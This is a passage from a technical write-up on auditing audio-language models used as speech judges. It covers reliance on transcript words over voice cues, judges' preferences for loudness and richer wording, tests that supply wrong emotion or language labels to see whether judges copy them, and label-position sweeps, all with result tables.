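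| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 30.7 | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 22.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 22.7 |
| Always giving the most common label | 16.9 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

A program that always answered with the same emotion would have beaten all five models on the conflict items, because one emotion accounts for 39.0% of them. The models scored almost as well on these items as on the agreement items, but this doesn't show that they handled conflict well. A constant answer would also have beaten all five on the sounds without words.

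Chen and colleagues prefer a different baseline, the chance agreement p_e in Cohen's kappa. It is the sum over emotions of pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is how often the model gives emotion i and qᵢ is how often i is correct. On the conflict items it is 22.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.0% for Baichuan-Omni, which makes their kappas about 0.19 and 0.07. By this measure Gemini's answers contain some information about the clips, even though a constant answer would be right more often. An evaluator testing whether the judge responds to the audio should use the chance-corrected figure, and one deciding whether to deploy the judge should also consider how often a constant answer would be right.

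Comparisons across the columns are risky because each condition uses different recordings, from acted studio speech to spontaneous conversation. LISTEN also includes a cleaner test, which adds a transcript to the same clips. On the neutral sentences, this lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%. The transcript only repeated words already in the audio, so adding them in writing must have made the model use the audio less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose from 34.9% to 41.7%.

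However, the models did worst on laughter and sighs, which contain no words, so overreliance on words can't explain all the errors. At least part of the problem is that the models recognize emotion in sound poorly, and a prompt telling them to ignore the words won't fix that.

Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, used controlled speech synthesis to create recordings in which the speaker's claim about the voice contradicts how it sounds, as when someone speaking quickly claims to be speaking slowly. Their benchmark, VoxParadox, has 2,000 verified examples across ten tasks. The models had low accuracy on the true property of the voice and strongly tended to give the answer implied by the words. Audio Flamingo 3 was right on 17.40% of items. Pang and colleagues raised this to 65.20% with corrective methods, so a model of this type can be made to use the voice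 far more than it does by default.

Some attempted repairs have failed. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) covers six models and 3,594 conflict items on emotion, speaker identity, and sarcasm and pacing. Its experiments strengthened the audio signal inside the models, but no setting restored answers based on the audio. One of the techniques also failed on the task other researchers designed it for, so its failure here reveals little about why the models favor the words over the audio.

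The evaluator should run the conflict test with the prompt that the judge will actually use, because a judge might identify a sarcastic tone when asked about it but disregard it when scoring a reply for helpfulness. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tests live voice systems, which could mostly recognise distress when someone asked about it specifically. Yet in one result, described by the blog Language Log (2026) in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, GPT Realtime 2 ended a call from an emergency caller who was crying but insisted that everything was fine. The paper also summarises work by Corrêa and colleagues on four spoken language models, whose answers about emotion followed the words much more than the voice even when the prompt told them to ignore the words.

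The models in LISTEN date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the pattern was still present in October 2026. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, the models that were at chance on neutral sentences were close to perfect when the speaker described the pain in words. Kimi-Audio, for example, went from 50.0% to 89.1% with audio alone.

### Changing a cue that should not count

In the third test the evaluator starts with one recording, alters a single property, and asks the judge to compare the altered clip with the original. If the property is irrelevant to the attribute, a valid judge should prefer each clip half the time or call a tie. Huo and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Netflix carried out the fullest audit of this kind, published in September 2026. (Other audits keep the transcript fixed and vary the speaker or the voice.)

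They tested six judges. Four were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Omni to assess speech: SpeechJudge-BTRM, SpeechJudge-GRM, UniSRM and SQ-LLM. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are general models prompted to judge quality. SpeechJudge-BTRM only scores single clips, so the pairwise tests used the other five judges, including SpeechJudge-GRM, which only compares pairs. A win for the altered clip counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, averaged over both orders of the two clips. Fifteen listeners with native or near-native English judged 60 of the pairs, giving 449 valid answers.

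| Altered clip against original | Judges' mean preference (range) | Listeners' mean preference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 dB louder | 0.578 (0.541–0.616) | 0.612 (0.548–0.671) |
| Richer wording | 0.707 (0.570–0.846) | 0.547 (0.464–0.627) |
| Happy instead of neutral | 0.531 (0.470–0.598) | 0.407 (0.326–0.488) |
| Sad instead of neutral | 0.403 (0.328–0.555) | 0.217 (0.129–0.320) |

The loudness test used 80 sentences synthesized with four text-to-speech systems and set to the same level. The signal was then multiplied by 10^(g/20) to change it by g decibels. At an increase of 6 dB, which roughly doubles the amplitude, every pairwise judge favored the louder clip at a statistically significant rate. The mean preference for the louder clip was 0.578, or about 16 percentage points more wins than losses, which is modest for one comparison but enough to reorder two systems of similar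 quality. At 3 dB, only Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a significant preference, of 0.528. The original clips were fairly quiet, at −30 LUFS, compared with −23 LUFS for the audit's emotional recordings. The judges may therefore have favored an ordinary listening level over a low one, and the result doesn't show that they would keep favoring louder speech as the level rises further.

The richness test used 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one from Wikipedia and the other a human simplification, such as "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide." The same system and voice spoke both sentences in each pair. Judges preferred the fuller sentence at a mean rate of 0.707, well above the listeners' interval. Only GRM, at 0.570, fell within it. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence its verdict barely changed its preference, which went from 0.701 to 0.695.

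Because the fuller sentence is also longer, Huo and colleagues controlled for duration. They padded the short clip with silence until it was as long as the fuller one, and separately they repeated its speech. Neither change helped the short clip, which had mean preferences of 0.41 with padding and 0.46 with repetition against the unaltered version. Judges still preferred the fuller sentence to the padded clip at a rate of 0.70. Huo and colleagues concluded that the judges were rewarding richer speech rather than length alone.

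That conclusion holds better for some judges than for others. UniSRM chose the clip padded with silence over the plain one at a rate of only 0.082, so its 0.954 preference for rich over padded speech is partly a penalty for the padding. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, matching the duration reduced the preference for richer speech from 0.664 to 0.544, so richness explains little of that preference. Excluding UniSRM, the average preference for richer speech at matched duration is 0.63. Padding with silence equalises length, but it also introduces a defect that a quality judge could reasonably penalise.

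To test the effect of emotion, the study used 800 human recordings in which ten speakers each said the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. Three of the five pairwise judges significantly favored happy over neutral delivery, while listeners leaned toward neutral. Listeners also marked sad speech down much more heavily than the judges did, and one judge, UniSRM, slightly preferred the sad clip. The study found no consistent preference for speakers of one gender or accent, although all its material was in English and came from a limited set of speakers.

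### Scores, comparisons and explanations

The loudness preference was much easier to see in pairwise comparisons than in pointwise scores. SQ-LLM gave the original and the 6 dB louder clips identical scores, but preferred the louder clip at a rate of 0.591 when given both. A scale with few steps can't register small differences. Pairwise comparisons also revealed more about how UniSRM responds to silence. Adding a second of silence at each end of a clip left 86% of its scores unchanged, but it chose the padded clip over the original at a rate of only 0.069.

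Huo and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison makes shortcuts more visible and gives them more influence on the verdict, but their tables contain exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave silence-padded clips significantly higher scores, by about half a point out of ten, but showed no preference in pairs. UniSRM scored angry speech well below neutral speech but was close to indifferent when comparing the two. Testing only the pairwise format would miss both effects, so a judge that will be used for scoring needs to be tested on scoring.

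Slot preference may also have hidden some of the cue preferences that the pairwise tests were meant to measure. In the richness test, GRM chose the second clip in 91.6% of the comparisons where it picked a winner. Slot preference pulls the rates of choosing the louder or richer clip toward 0.5, as it does win rates. GRM's small preferences, 0.541 for louder clips and 0.570 for richer ones, may therefore understate how it reacts to those cues when it attends to the content.

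Developers could find shortcuts by reading judges' rationales if the rationales named the cue. Huo and colleagues checked whether they did by counting cue-related words. UniSRM preferred louder clips, but none of its rationales in the loudness test contained "loud" or "volume", and under 1% mentioned level, amplitude or decibels. All of them used general terms such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality". In the richness test, at most 3% of rationales from the three judges examined mentioned length. Four judges mentioned repetition more often, in 5.7% to 27.9% of cases.

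A judge can describe the sound accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. GRM compared a neutral and a sad reading of one sentence by the same person, and gave the neutral reading a 9 and the sad one a 2. Its rationale correctly described the slower pace and the pauses in the sad reading, but called the human speaker "highly artificial and robotic".

Word counts don't show what caused any particular verdict, because "prosody" could refer to the feature that the researchers changed, and a model can use a cue without mentioning it. But they do mean that the absence of "loud" from an explanation is no evidence that loudness didn't affect the verdict, so reading rationales can't replace changing the volume and running the judge again.

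### Who decides that a cue is invalid?

Listeners preferred the louder clip slightly more often than the judges did, so comparing the judges with people could not have exposed the loudness shortcut and would have rewarded it. On the loudness pairs, a judge that always chose the louder clip would have an agreement rate of 0.612 with the listeners (counting ties as half), compared with 0.5 for a judge that chose at random. Fine-tuning a judge on human preferences between clips of unequal volume can also teach it that louder is better, even if the labels accurately record what people chose.

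Listeners were asked which clip had "better overall naturalness and speech quality", so one could treat their answers as correct by definition. Huo and colleagues reject this for loudness, but for richness and emotion they use the listeners' answers as the standard and look for places where the judges depart from it. The choice of standard affects the result. If listeners had set the standard for loudness too, the judges' average preference would not have counted as a shortcut. If the rule for loudness applied to emotion, the penalty for sad speech might count as a shortcut that judges and people share, because a speaker who sounds sad is not speaking less naturally.

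An evaluator choosing between speech systems can reasonably treat loudness and emotional delivery differently. Listeners can turn up the volume themselves, and developers can easily match it across systems, so a preference for loudness doesn't show which system is better. Emotional delivery, however, is part of what a speech system produces. But an evaluator who wants to predict which station announcement passengers will prefer over a fixed loudspeaker should count loudness.

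Listeners' answers also depend on what they know about a clip's purpose. The listeners in this study heard isolated sentences, and one of the sad recordings was "One two three, where is your breakfast", which gives no reason to sound sad. Their preference for neutral delivery is therefore a poor guide to how an audiobook narrator should read a funeral scene. An audiobook developer might treat the penalty for sadness as a serious error even though the listeners agreed with it.

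Whoever will act on the verdicts therefore has to decide whether a cue is valid, and a listening test can inform that decision but not settle it. The evaluator should write down the expected result before running the probe. Otherwise, they can too easily excuse an unwelcome preference afterwards because people share it, or condemn one because people don't. An evaluator who can't decide whether loudness is a valid cue can set all clips to the same level. Emotional delivery can't be handled this way, because removing it would remove part of the performance that the judge is supposed to assess.

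## Wrong-label controls: does the judge copy a supplied label?

A blueprint can contain a specialist label that already answers the question the judge is asked. In a wrong-label control, the evaluator replaces this label with a false one, changes nothing else, and counts how often the verdict matches the false label. A judge that copies will repeat nearly all the false labels, while a judge that weighs the label against the recording should reject at least those that plainly don't fit.

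### What the emotion classifier contributes to TRACE

In TRACE, the blueprint system of Chandra and colleagues, the judge model reads the two blueprints and gives separate verdicts on content, voice quality and delivery. Each verdict can be reply 1, reply 2, both good or both bad. A fixed rule, not the judge, then combines these into an overall verdict. On SpeakBench, the rule follows the content verdict and uses the other two to break ties. On S2S-Arena, another collection of spoken replies, a reply with unacceptable content or delivery can't be acceptable overall.

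Chandra and colleagues compared TRACE with a judge given the audio and one given only the transcripts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for all three. They then removed one group of fields at a time from the blueprint. The table gives agreement with human labels, in percent. Guessing among the four verdicts would score 25%. The last row shows what a judge would score by always giving the same answer, calculated from the counts of human labels.

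| Judge | SpeakBench, overall | SpeakBench, delivery | S2S-Arena, overall | S2S-Arena, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 61.1 | 21.4 | 47.5 | 37.7 |
| Transcript only | 62.7 | 29.8 | 45.9 | 35.4 |
| TRACE | 68.6 | 39.6 | 57.0 | 48.1 |
| TRACE without emotion scores | 70.0 | 46.2 | 42.4 | 32.8 |
| TRACE without pitch, loudness and speed | 67.1 | 38.9 | 59.9 | 49.7 |
| Always "both bad" | 17.1 | 77.1 | 57.6 | 55.1 |

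On S2S-Arena, TRACE did better than the judge that read only transcripts, but it did worse than that judge without the emotion classifier's scores. Removing pitch, loudness and speed made little difference on either benchmark compared with random variation, which Chandra and colleagues put at about 3 points. On SpeakBench, TRACE judged delivery better without the emotion scores than with them.

Always answering "both bad" would have matched the gain on S2S-Arena, so that gain is also less impressive than it looks. TRACE picked a winner in 48.6% of the pairs that people had called both bad, compared with 70.7% for the audio judge. When people did pick a winner, TRACE agreed with them 73.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the audio judge. The emotion scores may therefore have helped mainly by making the judge stricter, since a score of "neutral 1.0" is a reason to fail a reply that ought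 to sound sympathetic.

TRACE's judge can't copy its answer from the emotion field, because "neutral" is not a verdict on which reply is better. In other protocols, the text given to the judge comes closer to containing the answer. In *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for speech translation, a text model reads a description of the emotion in each of two clips, reduces each description to a short label such as "cheerful" or "anxious", and scores how well the two match. It is instructed to judge "only vocal expression", but it receives no audio. If the descriptions name an emotion, the score depends heavily on the model that wrote them. If a judge is asked only which emotion the speaker expresses, it can answer by copying the classifier's label.

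### Seven conditions

Park and colleagues tested that last case in their July 2026 audit. Their blueprint contains a transcript, information about the speaker, and acoustic descriptors, which are measurements turned into phrases such as "mean pitch is high". It gives the classifier's top choice instead of the list of scores in TRACE. They ran each judge under seven conditions:

- *Audio*: the recording with no blueprint, to measure how well the judge can identify the attribute by listening.
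- *Skeleton*: the transcript and speaker information alone, to measure how much the words and the format give away.
- *Acoustic descriptors*: the skeleton plus the descriptors, to measure what the judge can infer from them when there is no label to copy.
- *True*: the same blueprint with the classifier's label added, to measure how much the label raises accuracy.
- *Wrong*: a false label in place of the classifier's, to see whether the judge trusts the label over the rest of the text.
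- *No frame*: the same false label without the statement that a classifier produced it, to see whether copying depends on that claim of authority.
- *Wrong + audio*: the blueprint with the false label, together with the recording, to see whether listening makes the judge reject the label.

The name "true" is slightly misleading, because the labels inserted in this condition must be the classifier's real output, errors included. Park and colleagues describe the inserted label as the classifier's correct prediction, but a judge copying labels that were always correct would score 1.00 on emotion. Five judges instead scored 0.80, which is the classifier's own accuracy.

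Park and colleagues chose the false labels using a fixed permutation, a one-to-one reassignment in which no label maps to itself. For example, every angry clip might get the label "sad" and every sad clip "happy". Each of the eight emotions has 30 clips, so each also serves as the false label for 30 clips. This prevents a bias toward one answer from being mistaken for copying, since a judge that always answers "happy" would match the false label on only 30 of the 240 clips, or 12.5%.

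The drawback is that each emotion always gets the same false label. "Neutral" is believable for a calm voice and absurd for a furious one, so how often the judge copies the label could depend on which emotions the permutation pairs. An evaluator can avoid this by listing the emotions in a circle and running the test seven times, moving every label one place further each time, so that every clip receives every false label once.

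### Emotion: the judges copied

The table shows accuracy on emotion. A judge that guessed at random would score about 0.13. GPT-4o replaces GPT-Audio in the five conditions without a recording.

| Condition | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-Audio | Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | Audio-Flamingo-3 | Voxtral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
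| Skeleton | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Acoustic descriptors | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| True | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No frame | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Wrong + audio | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The acoustic descriptors helped little, raising accuracy over the skeleton by at most 6 points, probably in part because such descriptions leave out so much. *Beyond Text* (2026) describes a similar method that reduces an utterance to six ratings, from "very low" to "very high", for the level and variation of volume, pitch and speaking rate. An angry shout and a delighted one could easily get the same ratings.

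The *wrong* condition can't show that a judge behaved badly, because the only informative item in the prompt is a label attributed to a classifier. The judge has no recording, the two sentences in the corpus are emotionally neutral, and the descriptors barely beat guessing. A sensible person given the same prompt would also repeat the label and score 0.00. The condition does show that the judges used the label, since a judge that ignored it would have been right about one time in eight.

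*Wrong + audio* is the condition that can separate copying from judging, because the judge can check the label against the recording. Five of the six judges still scored 0.10 or below. Audio-Flamingo-3 recovered to 0.38, far below the 0.68 it reached from the recording alone. GPT-Audio and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct identified the emotion in 29% and 35% of clips from the recording alone, but in none when the prompt also contained a false label.

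Low accuracy could also mean that the blueprint distracted the judges from the recording. The accuracies can't rule this out because none of the seven conditions combines the recording with a blueprint that lacks a label, and the tests on LISTEN showed that adding an accurate transcript can make a model worse at recognizing emotion in speech. But distraction should produce scattered errors. In a separate run with audio, Park and colleagues counted how often the judges gave the false label. GPT-Audio and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct gave it at a rate of 1.00, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking at 0.91, Gemini-3-Flash and Voxtral at 0.86, and Audio-Flamingo-3 at 0.52. A judge choosing wrong answers at random would give that label about one time in seven, so most of the errors were copies.

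Park and colleagues also repeated the tests with random variation in the models' outputs. No accuracy varied by more than 0.038, so the results don't depend on a single set of outputs.

The *no frame* results are much harder to believe. Four judges scored 0.53 to 0.63 with no recording, a neutral sentence and a false label that the prompt no longer credited to a classifier. Ignoring the label can't explain these scores, because the judges would have had only the transcript, the speaker information and the descriptors, which never supported an accuracy above 0.19. Something in that prompt must have revealed the right emotion, perhaps the classifier's real label left in another field. Park and colleagues offer no explanation, and until someone checks the prompts, the condition can't be used to assess whether a label's apparent authority makes judges copy it.

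### Language: was the label rejected by ear?

Park and colleagues ran the same conditions with language as the attribute, where guessing would score 0.25, and the results look very different.

| Condition | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-Audio | Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | Audio-Flamingo-3 | Voxtral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
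| Skeleton | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Acoustic descriptors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| True | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| No frame | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Wrong + audio | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Given the recording and a false label, four judges scored 0.97 or higher. Park and colleagues point out that the same four had scored 0.99 or 1.00 from audio alone. They conclude that these judges overrode the label because they could identify the language from the audio, and that a judge copies the label when it can't recover the attribute that way.

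However, the transcript in the blueprint already reveals the language, and five of the six judges scored 0.96 or more from the skeleton. The paper's text says that the skeleton left every judge at the base rate, but this is true only for emotion. Gemini-3-Flash rejected every false label without a recording, and so did GPT-4o, which received only text. A recording therefore could not have improved either judge's rejection rate.

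The difference between the emotion and language results therefore shows that judges reject a false label when something in the prompt lets them check it, but not that they check it by listening. The two attributes differ both in how easy they are to hear and in whether the transcript reveals them, and the audit did not vary these separately.

Other results in the paper give some better evidence for the authors' view. Adding the recording raised Qwen3-Omni-Instruct from 0.86 to 1.00 and Audio-Flamingo-3 from 0.80 to 0.97, so those two probably used the audio to reject some false labels. In the audit's reference-label tests, which supply no blueprint, Gemini-3-Flash never repeated a false language label, so it must have relied on the recording there. The two judges that best recognized emotion from the audio, Audio-Flamingo-3 and Gemini-3-Flash, also kept the most accuracy on emotion when given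 a false label. But six judges are a small sample, and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct copied the false emotion label every time even though it recognized emotion from the audio well above chance.

The two judges that Park and colleagues cite as weak at hearing language don't support the argument well. Voxtral scored 0.03 from audio alone, but a model that couldn't tell the four languages apart would still score about 0.25 by guessing or by always answering "English". The audit counts an output as a miss if it names none of the four languages, so Voxtral's low score suggests that most of its outputs contained no usable answer. In the reference-label tests on language, only 10% of its outputs were usable. Voxtral may have transcribed or answered the speech instead of naming the language, in which case its score doesn't measure how well it can identify languages from audio.

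Scoring rules can produce this kind of failure with any model. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which studies audio models that give in to a user's wrong suggestion, reports that Audio-Flamingo-3 broke the required answer format in all 1,319 of its outputs on one set of mathematics questions. Every output was a plain letter, which the study's fallback rule could read, but a stricter rule would have given the model a score of zero.

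Qwen3-Omni-Thinking's language scores have a similar problem. It named the language correctly from 47% of skeletons, while Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, built on the same base model, did so from 99%. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking's accuracy rose to 56% with a false label added, which is hard to explain if the score reflects how well it identifies languages. Evaluators should report the share of usable outputs next to each accuracy, and should not interpret a low score as poor audio perception until that share is close to 1.

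Two small changes would properly test the paper's interpretation. The evaluator could delete the transcript from the language blueprint, leaving the recording as the only check on the false label. For emotion, they could use sentences whose words reveal the feeling, such as "I'm furious", and see whether the judges reject false labels without the audio. If both changes had the expected effect, whether the judge has something to check the label against would explain the results better than which attribute the label describes.

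### Is copying rational?

A judge might be right to copy the supplied label. Gemini-3-Flash identified the emotion correctly in 47% of clips, while the classifier did so in 80%, so a judge given both figures would usually do better to use the classifier's label when the two disagree.

The odds are easy to work out under three assumptions: the eight emotions are equally common, the judge and the classifier make errors independently, and each spreads its errors evenly over the seven wrong emotions. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy from audio and *s* the classifier's. The label is right and the judge has made this particular error with probability s(1 − a)/7. The judge is right and the classifier has made this particular error with probability a(1 − s)/7. The sevens cancel, which leaves

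odds in favour of the label = s(1 − a) / (a(1 − s))

With a = 0.47 and s = 0.80, the odds favor the label over the judge by about 4.5 to 1. Allowing for clips where both are wrong, the label would be right in 70% of disagreements, the judge in 15% and neither in 15%. The odds favor the label whenever s is greater than a. For Audio-Flamingo-3, with a = 0.68, they are still 1.9 to 1. If the labels had been the classifier's real output, the judge that resisted them most would have been more accurate if it had always adopted them.

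The judge received one clip at a time, so its input couldn't show that all 240 labels in the audit were false. This is a serious objection to treating every copied label as a fault.

The calculation uses average accuracy, but a judge recognises emotion better in some clips than in others. Under the same assumptions, the classifier gives the true emotion 80% of the time and any particular wrong one about 2.9% of the time (0.20/7), a ratio of 28. The judge should reject the label if the recording makes the judge's own answer more than 28 times as likely as the labelled emotion. A mumbled clip would rarely meet that threshold, but a clip of a man shouting in rage, labelled "calm", should. A judge that deferred rationally would therefore copy many labels but reject some on the clearest clips. Audio-Flamingo-3 and Gemini-3-Flash loosely fit that description, but GPT-Audio and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct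 don't, unless they were uncertain about every clip.

The assumption that errors are evenly spread is also doubtful. The emotion classifier in TRACE's blueprint has no category for "calm", one of the eight emotions in the audit's corpus. If the audit's version used the same categories, it missed all 30 calm clips, which account for more than half of its roughly 48 errors, and was right on about 91% of the rest. A judge given this information would have reason to rely on the label more for most clips and much less for quiet, even voices.

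Nothing in the audit's description of the blueprint suggests that the judge received the classifier's accuracy, which it would have needed to weight the label correctly. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) tested whether models rely sensibly on a supplied transcript of speech. He paired natural speech with a transcript in which he had changed one detail, such as "three cats" to "five cats", then asked about that detail. In the prompt, he warned the model that the transcript might be wrong and told it to answer from what it heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the altered transcript in 16.6% of trials and GPT-4o in 23.2%.

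Billa then replaced the recording with a speech recogniser's transcript, so that the models compared two texts, and the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. Reliability can't explain that difference for Gemini, which answered more accurately from the audio (97.2%) than from the recogniser's transcripts (93.9%). Gemini gave a source more weight because it was written. A judge that does this will sometimes copy a label even when the audio is better evidence.

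The models did respond to reliability, however. On the English and Japanese items, Gemini followed the altered transcript in 19% of trials under the standard warning and in 3.8% when the prompt called it "deliberately corrupted". These figures come from older models answering questions about words, so they may not carry over to judges of emotion. An evaluator can still use the same method by stating in the prompt that the classifier is right 95%, 80% or 20% of the time and checking whether copying falls accordingly. Copying should fall steeply if the judge defers rationally, and a judge that copies equally often at 95% and 20% is ignoring the stated accuracy.

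The classifier's confidence could serve the same purpose. In *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 received a small classifier's label and confidence, and tended to override the label when confidence was low. TRACE supplies scores that could be used this way, but in its published example they are 1.0 for neutral and 0.0 for everything else, so they show the judge no uncertainty about the label.

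### Answers the judge already had right

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) faced the same objection in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, which studies language-model agents that use web search, a second model or a code executor. They altered the tools' output and measured how often 14 models passed on the false content. Adoption alone doesn't prove overreliance, because people give agents tools to provide information the models often lack. They therefore also report an override rate, which counts only items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. It averaged 56.4% for search, 26.8% for the second model and 33.5% for the code executor.

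An evaluator can do this with an audio judge by running it three times on the recording alone, keeping the clips it gets right at least twice, and adding false labels to those clips. The published accuracies already give a minimum for the share of correct answers lost when a false label is added. Gemini-3-Flash was right on 47% of clips without a label and on 10% with a false one, so it lost at least 79% of its correct answers. Audio-Flamingo-3 lost at least 44%, and GPT-Audio and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct lost all of theirs, though some of those answers will have been lucky guesses.

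Overriding a correct answer can be reasonable, because the model has no confirmation that the answer was correct. A person whose long multiplication disagrees with a calculator usually trusts the calculator. Adopting a supplied value is harder to excuse when the value can't be true. Yang and colleagues also replaced search results with unrelated values, in one case giving "11" as the name of the German chancellor, and the models adopted such values 12.6% of the time.

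A model that receives outside information doesn't necessarily copy it as often as the judges in the audio audit did. *ToolGate* (2026) examines an agent that uses tools to answer questions about images. When the agent's initial answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. That figure is approximate because another model decided which outputs were wrong, and two runs of that check disagreed on 35% of the items. The agent may also have been better at interpreting images than the audio judges were at interpreting audio.

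### What the judge adds to the classifier

If copying the supplied label is rational, the judge contributes very little. Under the assumptions that gave odds of 4.5 to 1, a judge that cannot identify which clips it processes accurately will be right most often if it always copies the classifier's label. Its verdicts may well be right, but they add no evidence beyond that label.

This matters most when a developer has already used the same classifier earlier. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) used emotion2vec, the classifier family in TRACE, to help decide which synthetic recordings to keep for *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* That is a sensible way to check a recording, but if someone then evaluated those recordings with a blueprint judge that copied emotion2vec's label, the judge would approve them largely because the classifier already had.

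An evaluator can test whether a judge adds anything by comparing it with a simple rule that uses the same evidence. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Vote* for language models that classify rows of a table after seeing eight similar labelled rows. Their simple rule was a vote among those eight rows, with more similar rows counting for more. Over 19 datasets, the vote was right 85.50% of the time and the best language model 85.26%. The model beat the vote by 3.60 points when the eight labels split evenly, but did worse than the vote when most of them agreed. They also counted the cases where a model was right and the vote was wrong, and the reverse.

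For an audio judge, the simple rule is to accept the classifier's label. On the audit's emotion clips, the classifier was right about 192 times and wrong about 48 times. A judge's contribution beyond this rule is the number of wrong labels it corrects minus the number of right labels it replaces with wrong ones. Without a recording, the contribution was zero for five judges and negative for Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, which scored 0.69. The contribution with a recording can't be calculated, because none of the seven conditions supplies both the audio and the classifier's real label. A developer would use both together, so an evaluator repeating the audit should add that condition.

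### When the label is only part of the answer

A judge like TRACE's uses emotion to decide whether a reply is suitable, so the evaluator also has to test that decision. Miller and colleagues built items in which a user says the same sentence in two tones, each calling for a different reply. The judge hears one version and chooses between the two replies. In two further tests, the judge names the emotion from the recording, and chooses the reply when the prompt states the emotion in words.

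When told to attend to tone, Gemini 3 Pro chose the right reply from the recording 65.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It still chose the wrong reply on 26% of the items where it had passed both further tests, which showed that it could recognise the emotion and identify the reply that suited it but didn't reliably combine the two. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion. Writing the emotion into the prompt can therefore help even a judge that recognises it from the recording, which is an argument for using blueprints with such judges too.

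The same items could serve as a wrong-label control for such judges. The evaluator would play the frustrated version, state in the blueprint that the user sounds cheerful, and see which reply the judge prefers. A judge that takes the emotion from the blueprint will choose the reply meant for a cheerful user. The test should use only recordings whose emotion the judge has already identified correctly, so that a wrong choice can't be explained by a failure to recognize the emotion in the audio.

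## Position sweeps: moving a wrong label around the prompt

A position sweep tests whether a judge's tendency to repeat a supplied label depends on where the label appears in the prompt. The evaluator keeps the audio fixed, states the same wrong label at several positions in turn, and compares how often the judge repeats it. A judge may have good reason to copy a label that is more reliable than its own analysis of the audio. But that can't explain why it would repeat a label placed before the question and reject the same label placed after it, because the label is equally reliable in both positions.

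Park and colleagues did this in their July 2026 audit with a reference label and the recording, but no blueprint. Suppose that the speaker sounds sad and the false label is "happy". The four placements would look roughly like this (the wording is illustrative):

- *Before the question*: "The reference emotion is happy. What emotion does the speaker express?"
- *After the question*: the same two sentences in reverse order.
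- *System instruction*: the label is in the standing message that tells the model what its job is.
- *Rubric*: the label is in a hint sentence among the judging criteria.

They also ran a matched condition, in which the reference label was correct. A judge that uses references well should be more accurate in the matched condition than without a label, and should rarely repeat a false label, wherever it appears in the prompt.

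The reference-follow rate is the share of wrongly labelled clips on which the judge gives the supplied label:

RF = P(answer = supplied label | supplied label is wrong)

An output that contains no usable answer counts as not following. To compare attributes with different numbers of possible answers, K, the audit also reports a chance-normalised rate:

normalised RF = max(0, (RF − 1/(K−1)) / (1 − 1/(K−1)))

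The score is 1 if the judge always repeats the false label and 0 if it does so no more often than chance. The audit sets chance at 1/7 (0.14) for the eight emotions and 1/3 for the four languages.

### Results on emotion

The first two columns of figures give accuracy, and the other four give the raw reference-follow rate.

| Judge | Accuracy, no label | Accuracy, correct label | Before question | After question | System instruction | Rubric |
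|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

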